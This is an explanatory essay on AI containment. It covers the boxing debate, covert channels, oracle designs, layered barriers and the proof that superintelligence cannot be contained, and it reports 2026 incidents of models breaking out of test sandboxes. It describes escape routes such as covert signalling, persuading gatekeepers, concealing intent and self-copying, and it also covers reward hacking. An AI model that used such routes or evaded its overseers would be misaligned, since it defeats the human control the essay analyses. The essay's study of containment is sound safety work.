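# Can an AI system escape its containment or its objective? The arguments, the challenges and the evidence

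## What containment and escape mean, and what is in dispute

AI containment, which many writers call boxing, is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, so that people can study or use it without having to trust it. Discussions of it tend to start with one person suggesting that operators keep a powerful system in a sealed computer, with a single channel to them, until they are sure it is safe. Another person replies that it would get out, probably by talking one of the operators into releasing it. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of this argument, splits the disagreement into whether people can prevent a system from interacting with the world and whether they can prevent it from convincing someone to let it out.

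The exchange took shape when such systems were hypothetical. Both speakers usually had in mind a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest. Companies now run real systems inside boxes every day. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same terms for the thought experiment and the daily practice.

### The terms

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) defines containment as the barriers that stop a system from actions such as falsifying its tests or breaking into other computers, and uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. Containment works the same way whatever the system is trying to do, so the operator does not need to know the system's goals.

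A box is whatever arrangement people set up to contain a system. It can be a sealed computer or just a rule about who may talk to the system. A sandbox is a narrower kind of box, an isolated computing environment where a program runs without access to other systems. Web browsers, for example, run a page's code in a sandbox so that it can't read the files on the visitor's computer. AI companies use larger sandboxes. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a slide presentation.

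An oracle is a contained system that may only answer questions, like a helpline adviser who can tell a caller how to reset a boiler but cannot touch it. A gatekeeper is a person who can release a contained system or act on what it says.

An objective is what people told or trained a system to achieve, which may differ from what they intended. For example, a call centre may want its staff to solve customers' problems but pay them by the number of calls they close. Staff who hang up early then meet the objective but leave problems unsolved.

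### Four things people call escape

Escape generally means that an AI system gains reach or influence that its containment was meant to prevent. Writers apply the word loosely to at least four different events, one of which involves no new reach.

In the literal sense, escape means breaking a technical barrier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines a sandbox escape as a case in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should not reach. It distinguishes this from misconfiguration, where somebody left a way out open by mistake. The model can get out in both cases, but only the first is evidence against the barrier itself. Barriers can also fail in ways their builders never considered. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy imagines a system that sends hidden signals in Morse code by controlling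 its processor's cooling fan.

A system can also do harm without crossing any barrier, through outputs that its operators allow. An oracle might answer a question with a plan that works as promised but also has an effect that nobody checked for. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle among the dangers. People who come to rely on an oracle for every decision give it a great deal of influence, even if it only answers questions.

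A person can also release the system. In the classic version, the system persuades its gatekeeper to let it out, but gatekeepers may also do so for their own reasons. Babcock and colleagues worry that a researcher who finds a container too restrictive will break something security-critical to get around a limitation. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, the AI-risk writer Yudkowsky recalls a time when optimists could promise that nobody would be foolish enough to connect such a system directly to the internet. Most laboratories now train their systems on online cloud services, and no system had to persuade them to do it.

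In the remaining event, a system pursues something other than what its designers intended while it is still contained. The common form is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route the designers did not intend. In OpenAI's example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. A sandbox would not have prevented this. Babcock and colleagues raise a more serious version when they discuss air-gapping, the physical disconnection of a computer from outside networks. They point out that an air gap keeps a system off the internet but does not protect the integrity of the tests people run on it or of the monitoring.

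A system can also cross a barrier while keeping to its task. Anthropic reviewed incidents from 2026 in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computers, and reported that the models had never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they were given. A model more devoted to its task would have behaved no better, and might have behaved worse.

### A short history of the argument

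People worried about keeping AI under control before the current terms for the problem existed. In a 1965 passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not say what would happen if it was not.

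The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler later proposed confining such machines, physically or by rules, and examining their results before using them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually give them helpful advice that also enabled it to escape.

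In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the question into the AI-box game, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) formally defined the confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. He notes in his later essay that security specialists already knew of the problem, since Butler Lampson had asked in 1973 how to run a program so that it could pass information only to its caller.

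In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed boxing as one form of what he called capability control. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* lists other forms, including stunting, which limits a system's abilities or information, and tripwires, which shut a system down if it exceeds a set limit. Bostrom contrasts capability control with motivation selection, which tries to shape a system's goals.

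AI systems crossed real boundaries in 2026. In the most prominent case, OpenAI models left a test environment that had no internet access and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported the incident that July in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*.

### The strong claim and the modest claim

People who say "it would get out" rarely specify which system or which box they mean. The strong pessimistic claim is that any box that leaves an AI system usable will fail if the system is capable enough. Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) takes this side, and quotes an earlier paper's judgement that researchers generally agree confinement is "impossible to successfully maintain". That may overstate the agreement, since a 2017 paper by Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, attributed the view only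 to "some".

The modest optimistic claim is that a given box will hold a given system for a given time. Babcock and colleagues need only this claim. They accept that containment is not a long-term solution, and want to use it to test systems while researchers work on more robust safety properties, such as a system's disposition to let people find and fix its faults.

The two claims are compatible. Suppose that a single number measured capability. The strong claim would then be that for every usable box *B* there is some level *k(B)*, and any system above that level gets out. The modest claim is about one system, and it is true whenever that system's capability stays below *k(B)* for the period in question. If one box fails at level 40 and a better one at level 70, a system at level 30 stays in both, which is consistent with the strong claim. Yampolskiy holds both claims. He thinks long-term,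 secure confinement is unlikely, and hopes that his protocol will give researchers a little more time.

A single number is a simplification, because a system might be brilliant at finding flaws in software but poor at persuasion, and the same box could then have a high threshold for one kind of escape and a low one for another. The period also needs care, because a system may think much faster than the people guarding it. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than its jailers, so it experiences a year in about 32 seconds of their time, and a box that held it for four hours would have held it through more than four centuries of its own thinking.

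The strong claim can also be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, each box has its own breaking point, but builders can always make a better box and might keep ahead of the systems. On the stronger reading, there is one level of capability above which no usable box holds, however well engineered. A bare statement that confinement cannot last is compatible with either reading, but Vinge's word "intrinsically" suggests that he meant something like the stronger one.

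To refute the strong claim, someone would have to produce a usable box and show that no system, however capable, could get out of it. Tests alone cannot show this, because whenever a box holds, a pessimist can reply that the system inside was not capable enough. But until proponents say how capable a system must be to escape, the strong claim gives no prediction about any particular system. An argument might refute the claim, either through a proof about the box or by showing that capability has a limit below the level needed to escape. Armstrong's paper finds no strong reason to put such a limit at the human level, though there could be one higher up. A proof might also settle the matter in the pessimists' favour. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) attempted one in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, using results about what computer programs can and cannot decide.

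A single escape refutes the modest claim for that box, that system and that period, but confirming the claim is harder than it looks. Babcock and colleagues cite Schneier's law, a maxim from computer security: "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." A builder's own failure to find a way out is therefore little evidence that the box is secure. They searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They also take seriously the possibility that a capable system would avoid attention until it was confident of being beyond human control. A week without an escape is then weak evidence for the claim, unless the testers have some reason to think that the system was trying to leave.

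Some optimists go well beyond the modest claim. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who doubted that Bostrom had thought enough about pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who sees this as an engineering problem and expects people to reprogram AIs that perform badly. Both proposals work only if the operators notice the problem in time and can still act. Kelly added that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, but that was no longer true in 2026.

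Even where the modest claim is true, it does not settle what anyone should do. The same reading-group notes suggest that boxing may only delay a superintelligence, because a less careful group can build one without a box. What researchers could accomplish during that delay looks like a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Two people who agree about every existing sandbox can still disagree about containment because they answer this question differently.

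The strong claim depends heavily on the word "usable". A box that let nothing out, not even an answer, might contain any system, but it would be useless. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", which are quite different objections. Vinge's case against building rules into a machine is of the "pointless" kind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly inferior to unrestricted ones, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. If the objection is pointlessness, the strong claim is mostly about what people will accept, whereas if it is impossibility, the claim is about how little information a box can let through and still be worth running.

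## Arguments about whether a confined system must leak

The question of how much a confined system leaks is older than the worry about superintelligence. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program won't pass the data to the program's owner. The program might do its job perfectly and still leak the data, usually without the customer noticing. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

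### The confinement problem

Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak information into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the program can write to and its owner can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, where the amount charged can carry a coded message. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can signal to anyone else using the computer by slowing it down at some moments and not at others. Lampson pointed out that suitable coding makes such a signal reliable however faint it is, though it may be very slow.

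Total isolation, in which a confined program never calls any other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. His more usable rules let the program call other programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts, and require the customer to determine in advance what goes into the remaining channels. For the bill, the customer calculates the charge without input from the program. To control the channel through the computer's speed, the operating system might have to hold the program to a set pace. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson also suggested limiting how much the covert channels can carry, for customers who can tolerate some leakage. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner found in a 1975 comment that designers could close the storage and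 legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

Both sides of the later dispute can find support in Lampson's paper. He thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and argued that an operating system could block them. But he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His own list contained only the examples he had been able to think of.

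Lampson's rules protect a program's caller by stopping the program from sending information to anyone else. Yampolskiy applied this framework to AI, but an AI system might manipulate the caller. A box could satisfy all of Lampson's rules and still deliver a harmful answer to the caller. The purchase-order trick doesn't work for AI either, because a caller who could fix the answer in advance would have no reason to ask.

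### The leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers asked what perfect confinement would require. He suggested creating AI systems inside a simulated world whose laws prevent anything inside from affecting anything outside. People could watch how the systems behaved there, and give them access to the real world only if they seemed benign. He called this ideal a "leakproof singularity", using a common name for runaway growth in machine intelligence. Chalmers presented the idea in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which Wood (2009) discusses in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, and published the argument in 2010.

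Chalmers then argued that nobody can confine a system completely. A system that has no effect on people is of no use to them, so they must at least observe it, and doing so lets out information that affects them. They will also want some way to give the system more access if it passes their tests. A system that understands people well enough can therefore behave in whatever way will lead them to grant it. Chalmers thought this would hold even for a system that never communicated with its makers, provided it had enough human writing to model their psychology.

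The early steps of Chalmers's argument, which show that some information gets out, are hard to dispute. To show that this information will be enough to free the system, he needs two further premises: that some output the box allows would lead the observers to open it, and that the system can find that output. Both seem plausible for a superintelligence that can talk freely with the observers, but they are much less obvious for a weaker system or one whose communication is more restricted.

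A leakproof world would also have to keep information from getting in. Its designers could not talk to the systems or tell them about people, and would need to avoid quirks that might reveal that the world was designed. Today's language models fail this condition before anyone confines them, because companies train them on text written by people.

Chalmers thought that confining a superintelligence was almost certainly impossible, but he still recommended virtual worlds because people could expect at least an initial period in which to study less capable systems safely. If they disliked what they saw, they could slow the simulation down and work on other systems in the meantime. He was reluctant to switch it off, since that would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. Yampolskiy later designed his protocol for a more secure box in response to Chalmers.

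### Oracles and the price of an answer

An oracle has to let something out, so oracle proposals aim to control what that is. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as not particularly safe but "strictly safer" than general AI systems, and says many further precautions are possible. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists such precautions from Yampolskiy's paper and from *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They include limiting what passes between the system and people, periodically resetting its memory, and encrypting parts of it. "Strictly safer" seems right if people would take the same care with the same system whether they used it as an oracle or as a general AI, but it could be wrong if calling something an oracle made them trust it more.

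Yampolskiy's protocol permits only "safe questions", which people must be able to answer without the system's help and whose possible answers must look equally likely beforehand. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test, and asks which to try first. If exactly one works and the scientist picks at random, the cure takes either three or six years, with an average of four and a half. An honest system would reduce the wait to three years, while a hostile one could make it six, which could also happen if the scientist picked at random.

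This reasoning extends to an oracle that gives *k* yes/no answers. Suppose that if fair coins produced the answers instead, and people acted on them in the same way, the chance of disaster would be *p*. The coins would make all 2^*k* possible transcripts equally likely, so no single transcript can carry a chance of disaster above 2^*k* × *p*. A hostile oracle can do no worse than pick the most harmful transcript, so the same limit applies to it. With one answer, it can at most double the risk that a coin would pose.

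The limit makes a yes/no question safe to put to an untrusted oracle only if letting a coin decide it would be nearly harmless. Suppose people ask whether to connect the system to the internet, and connecting it would be a disaster. A coin would already give a 50% chance of disaster, so the limit rules nothing out. This condition excludes many of the questions people would want a superintelligence to answer.

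Twenty yes/no answers allow at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, different transcripts, which severely limits what the system can say. Twenty bits are enough to specify any four-letter word but not any string of five letters, and a one-kilobyte program would take about 400 such sessions to transmit. The limit restricts what people do in response much less. If engineers ask whether a dam is sound, a single "yes" may lead a town in its path to stay, because people have agreed to act on the answer. By the calculation above, twenty answers from the system could in the worst case carry about a million times the risk of twenty answers chosen by coin flips.

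The count of transcripts also assumes that the system can't vary its output in any other way. If it can decline to answer, each reply has three possible values and there are 3^20 transcripts, or about 3.5 billion. If observers can distinguish eight different delays before each reply, every answer carries three extra bits, and there are 2^80 transcripts, or about 1.2 × 10^24. Those delays are one of Lampson's covert channels, and operators could close it by releasing every reply at a fixed time.

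Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expected most oracles to have a motive to gain control by manipulating users through their answers. Their low-bandwidth oracle limits how much information an answer can carry, while their counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the motive. In the counterfactual design, some answers, chosen at random, are hidden from everyone. An automatic process later compares each hidden answer with the truth and scores the oracle. When people do read an answer, the oracle gets the same score whatever the answer was. An oracle that seeks only to maximize its score therefore gains nothing by influencing readers, and does best by accurately predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

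The design works only for questions whose answers people can eventually check without the oracle's help. It also assumes that the system pursues the score it was given, which is a separate dispute.

Each restriction makes the system less useful. Arbital's *Oracle* considers a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. It says people might be able to build one safely, but identifies no way to use it to save the world. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) likewise expected a very well isolated AI to be useful only for abstract mathematics.

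In a 2005 mailing-list message titled *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom suggested a way to get more out of a few answers. A wise user could ask questions that made later steps safer, and it might be easier to persuade people to do that first than to build a friendly world-transforming AI. A few answers could be worth a lot under this plan. But those answers would shape everything people built afterwards, and few people would accept even odds that the answers were right.

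Testing a system involves the same trade-off, since a test is informative only if the system can do something in it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, points out that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. In Turchin's summary of their work, light containment suits only limited systems, heavy containment is for superintelligence, and sensible researchers with limited resources would settle for something in between.

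### "That Alien Message"

Narrow channels protect less well if a system can do a great deal with very little information. Yudkowsky argued that this is possible in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), which puts humanity in the position of the boxed AI. People notice the stars flickering in a pattern of bright and dim, and start to decode it. The second 32 signals match the first 32 in all but 7 places, and the third 32 match the second in all but 9, so people can tell from the first 96 bits that the message is highly redundant. They later work out that they live in a simulation run by less intelligent beings. After studying their creators for a very long time by human standards, they find a way to act on the outside world and escape.

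To argue that even the best human scientists use evidence inefficiently, Yudkowsky claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would already be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The arithmetic behind this is correct but limited. A yes/no observation can at best halve the number of equally likely hypotheses, so 20 observations can single out one hypothesis in about a million, and 30 can single out one in about a billion. An uncompressed greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 2.5 million bits, most of them redundant.

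A common objection is that three frames of an apple contain almost nothing that favours general relativity over Newton's simpler theory. They don't include the observations that led physicists to prefer general relativity, such as those on the speed of light. Yudkowsky's claim allows for this, because he said only that the reasoner would be considering the theory, not that it would rank it first. But the example then proves less than it seems to, because a system planning an escape needs to know which of its hypotheses about the outside world is true, and the box may not supply the evidence it needs to tell.

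The ideal reasoner also has unlimited computing power, so it can work out what every hypothesis on its list predicts, and the right hypothesis is on that list from the start. A real system runs on whatever hardware its operators provide. The story assumes extraordinary capability and explores what would follow, so it is not evidence that any given system has that capability. To escape, the people in the story also need some way to affect their creators' world as well as learn about it, and a narrow output channel might deny them that.

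The story's best target is probably the plan to keep a system ignorant of its makers, which training on human text has already undermined.

### One failure is enough

A defender has to stop every escape attempt, because the system only has to succeed once. If each conversation independently has a chance *q* of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1%, that chance passes 50% at the 69th conversation and reaches about 63% by the 100th. Reducing *q* to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 conversations to 9.5%, but over 1,000 conversations it is again about 63%.

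Much of this depends on whether the conversations are independent. Suppose one gatekeeper in a hundred is persuadable and the other 99 would never give in. The overall risk is 1% if a single gatekeeper handles all 100 conversations, because they all test the same person, but 63% if 100 different people handle one each. On this simple model, operators should rotate their gatekeepers as little as possible. But a real gatekeeper may tire, and a system that remembers its failures may get better at persuading that person, so *q* could rise with each attempt. Resetting the system's memory between conversations would prevent only the second problem.

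Some people argue that a system's chance of talking its way out sets a floor on the risk of escape. If that chance is 1%, they say, no technical precaution can make the box more than 99% secure, because the gatekeeper could agree to disable the precautions. This is right if one person's consent is enough to disable them all. Turchin proposes that no individual should have the authority to release the system, and that a group should discuss any communication with it. The floor then depends on the chance of persuading the whole group, which could be much lower, unless one member persuades the others.

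### Layers of barriers

Suppose that a system must get past a sandbox, a network filter and a human reviewer, and that each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third barriers add nothing. Even if a shared cause, such as an administrator who can switch off all three, accounts for only 2 of each barrier's 10 percentage points, they fail together about 2.1% of the time, roughly twenty times as often as if their failures were independent.

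Turchin collected more than 50 containment ideas and arranged them in four levels modelled on the defences of a nuclear power station. The innermost level is a design that fails safely, followed by monitoring and automatic shutdown, then isolation from the outside world, and finally measures to stop a system that has already escaped. He calculated that many weak measures could together form a fairly good barrier, because about 30 independent measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only 4.2% of the time.

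The result depends heavily on how often each measure fails, which nobody has measured. If each measure fails 95% of the time, all 30 fail together 21% of the time. If each fails 99% of the time, all 30 fail together 74% of the time. The assumption that the measures fail independently is also doubtful, since many of them depend on outsiders being able to read the system's reasoning and would fail together if outsiders could not read it.

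Turchin himself reports the main objection to multiplying in this way, that a sufficiently powerful agent may be able to pass every stage or find a route around them all. Capability is a shared cause of failure, because whatever lets a system defeat one barrier makes it more likely to defeat the next. I think this is the strongest reason to distrust the multiplication for a superintelligence, but it is a much weaker reason for a system that struggles with each barrier separately.

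The nuclear comparison also shows that a barrier can contribute to an accident. Turchin notes that at Chernobyl the emergency rods, which were meant to stop the reaction, briefly increased it, and that the accident happened while the operators were simulating one.

### The case for boxes

Repeated escape attempts look much less threatening if operators notice failed ones and stop the system. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and operators detect a failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the system down for good. The chance that it ever gets out is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*), however many attempts it makes. With *s* at 1% and *d* at 50%, this is about 2%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts that nobody notices. Even if operators detect only one failure in ten, the chance is about 9%. The calculation assumes that operators don't restart the system or replace it with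 a similar one, since either would allow a new series of attempts.

A system that expected this treatment might wait for a better opportunity, giving its operators more time. But it might try at once if it expected them to replace it soon anyway, because even a 1% chance of success would be better than the alternatives.

Turchin hopes to catch a system before it makes any attempt. He credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with observing that some time must pass between a system's decision to turn against its operators and its ability to conceal that decision. A system cannot start hiding its thoughts until it has thought of hiding them, so that thought should be visible. This period might last only a millisecond, so an automatic monitor would have to catch it. The method also works only if outsiders can read the system's reasoning, and Turchin admits that a system might act effectively against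 people without forming any readable plan.

Physical limits help most against the literal kind of escape, in which a system copies itself elsewhere. Turchin took the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as 175 gigabytes. Sending a copy would take about four hours at 100 megabits per second, but more than 44,000 years through a covert channel that carries one bit per second. Lampson's less demanding option of limiting a leak therefore looks fairly effective against copying. Turchin warns that a system might compress itself into something smaller, though he thinks observers might notice such extensive changes. These limits give little protection against a system that persuades people, because a persuasive message can be as short as a sentence.

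Operators can also limit how often they use a system. Turchin considers an oracle with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error per question, and calculates that it would have about a 90% chance of answering 1,000 questions without one. That might be acceptable for a machine consulted only on the hardest problems. At the same error rate, a public service that answered a million questions a day would average 100 tragic errors daily. However, the number of questions can be a misleading measure of risk. Turchin suggests asking an oracle just once, for the code of a narrower program that could then search for life-extending drugs. The answer might run to millions of bits and be very hard to check.

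All of this works better for weaker systems, and Turchin proposes that there is a threshold below which an AI is useful but cannot break its containment from inside. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, which runs a steady chain reaction without letting it grow into an explosion. He suggests that a system equivalent to about 10 people working together might be safe to operate, and that one above the level of 1,000 people would break most of the defences on his list. He calls the lower figure an intuitive bet, based on how many people a boss typically manages in a small organisation, and does not explain how he arrived at the upper one. He says little about systems between the two levels. Finding the threshold by experiment would mean running systems close to it.

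A single scale may also be the wrong way to measure the danger. Turchin observes that a system's danger depends on a combination of its particular skills, its knowledge of the world and its general ability to solve problems, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The danger also depends on what people have connected the system to. A nuclear warning system, for example, could cause a catastrophe with far less ability than ten people have.

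## The proof that no program can detect every harmful program

Turchin's thresholds are guesses about how capable a system must be to escape. Alfonseca and colleagues tried to avoid such guesses by proving that containment fails in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2021. The core of the proof is short and correct, but it establishes much less than the title suggests. The proof depends on a result from the 1930s about programs that never finish.

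### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of working out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

Reading the code doesn't always help either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10^18, but proving that the program never stops would require proving the conjecture.

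Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program, *Halts*, always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write *Contrary*, which runs *Halts* on *Contrary*'s own code and does the opposite of what *Halts* predicts. If *Halts* predicts that *Contrary* will stop, *Contrary* runs forever, and if *Halts* predicts that *Contrary* will run forever, *Contrary* stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so *Halts* cannot exist.

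In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the letter X. Rice's theorem states that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program is longer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out this restriction and state the theorem for "any non-trivial property", which is too broad, but the error does not affect their main proof.

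### A perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem

The paper defines two functions. *Harm* takes a program and its input, and returns "true" if running the program on that input would harm people and "false" otherwise. *Control* uses that answer to block harmful runs and allow all others. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy does both, so a box that blocked every run would not count as containment, even though it would harm nobody.

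The proof then uses a program called *HaltHarm*, which takes any program *T* and any input *I*. It first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where *T* can't affect anyone. If that run finishes, *HaltHarm* carries out an instruction that harms people. Otherwise it never reaches that instruction, so *HaltHarm* does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.

Suppose that a perfect *Harm* existed. Applied to *HaltHarm* with *T* and *I* as its input, it would return "true" if *T* halts on *I* and "false" if *T* runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect *Harm*. There is no perfect *Control* either, because people could work out *Harm*'s answers from which runs *Control* allowed.

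These steps are valid. The paper also says that a harm-checker would have to simulate the program it was checking. That doesn't follow, because a checker could clear a program by reading its code and finding no harmful instruction. The proof doesn't need the claim about simulation, since it works however the checker reaches its answers.

Pérez-Acle shows that if a rule forbids a specific action, a checker can eventually catch every program that breaks the rule, by running each one until it does. But no checker can eventually clear every program that follows the rule, because a program that has behaved well so far may still break it later.

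### From programs to superintelligence

The argument so far does not involve intelligence. To extend it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate any computation, that it takes the state of the world as its input, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

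The proof depends on this assumption more than it seems to. *HaltHarm* is a single program, and it is unpredictable because it accepts an endless variety of inputs. One particular machine could be just as unpredictable if it ran whatever computation it received and then did harm or not depending on whether that computation finished. But a machine that can run any computation may never behave like that. An ordinary laptop could run any program if it had enough memory, but that doesn't make every use of it unpredictable.

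*HaltHarm* also needs no intelligence. The paper acknowledges that people run billions of programs without proof that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that it won't. It expresses doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because learning systems adapt. That judgement about learning systems may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't identify a level of capability above which boxes fail, which the strong claim needs.

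They also argue from Rice's theorem that people "may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". The theorem rules out a method that reads any program and always decides correctly whether it would display superintelligence, if superintelligence is a property of the program's behaviour. But people could still recognise a particular system from what it did, for instance if it kept solving problems that no expert had been able to solve. Rice's theorem also doesn't take speed into account. Two programs count as equivalent if they always give the same answers, even if one takes a second and the other a billion years, but few people would call the slow one superintelligent.

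The press reported the broad conclusion and mostly left out the conditions. Motherboard, a technology news site, covered the preprint and said it would be impossible to contain a superintelligent AI, although it added that this was "all theory". When the journal version appeared, the Max Planck Society, which employed two of its authors, issued a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The release called such control "fundamentally impossible". In it, the co-author Iyad Rahwan explained that if a containment program produced no output, people could not tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it.

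Alfonseca and colleagues had narrowed their claim by then. They wrote in the preprint that containment was impossible, but changed this to "total containment" in the journal version. They also allowed for approximate solutions, with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

### Why a particular program can still be safe

The month after the journal published the paper, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion that nobody could show a superintelligent system to be safe. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers want to know whether a particular program is safe. The researchers pointed out that no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet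 Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

Their simplest example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Engineers have also verified much larger programs, including an operating system. According to CSER, it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle, and programmers can choose to write code that is easy to verify.

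Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They argued that formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, works only for highly restricted programs such as train schedulers. They thought a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER answered that designers could build even a very capable AI that did not run arbitrary programs. It argued that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, and that a sensible system would choose routines likely to finish and to help. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but CSER's researchers thought hardly anyone would call people "unpredictable in principle" for that reason.

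The CSER researchers argued only that computability theory does not make safety work pointless. They did not say that AI systems would be easy to predict, and they warned that complex programs can have unintended consequences.

CSER is right about the logic. Yampolskiy, who is much more pessimistic about control, also writes in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs". The paper's own example of a hard problem fits CSER's reply too. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before it stops. No method identifies busy beavers of every size. The paper describes the five-state case as unresolved, with about 40 candidates that nobody had proved to run forever, but an online collaboration settled that case in 2024.

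The reply leaves open whether anyone can verify the systems that companies actually build. Some programs can be proved safe, but proving it for a particular program may be very hard, even if the program is short. If a programmer changed the Goldbach program so that it did something harmful on finding an exception, proving it safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved. Any proof of safety also needs an exact definition of harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume.

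### A cautious checker

A checker can avoid the theorem if it is allowed to reject harmless programs. For example, it could run each program in isolation for up to a million steps, approve those that stop within that limit and output only a single 0 or 1, and reject all others.

This checker always reaches a verdict, because it never runs a program for more than a million steps. It also makes no mistakes by its own standard, since every program it approves stops within that limit and outputs one bit. But it doesn't test whether a program is harmful, so it rejects a great many harmless ones.

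| Program | Is it harmful? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 and stops | No | Approve |
| Outputs 1 after two million steps | No | Reject |
| Prints a recipe for soup | No | Reject |
| Searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and does harm if it finds one | Nobody knows | Reject |
| Runs this checker on its own code and does harm if approved | No | Reject |

The last program is an attempt to repeat Turing's trick. To get the checker's verdict on itself, it has to run the checker, which in turn has to run the program, and this uses up the million steps before any verdict arrives. The checker correctly rejects the program for taking too long, and the program never gets the approval that would have triggered the harm.

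The example assumes that each program runs on one fixed input. If the input can vary, the checker has to run each program on every possible input, about a million for 20 bits and about 2 × 10^90 for 300 bits. The single bit can also be dangerous if people have agreed to act on it, as with the engineers' question about the dam.

Programmers already use checkers of this kind. Pérez-Acle cites a component of the Linux operating system that admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. He also cites the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which limits how much computation each transaction may use. To measure how often a cautious checker rejects safe programs, he tested one on very small abstract machines. The checker approved only machines with no forbidden action anywhere in them. It approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

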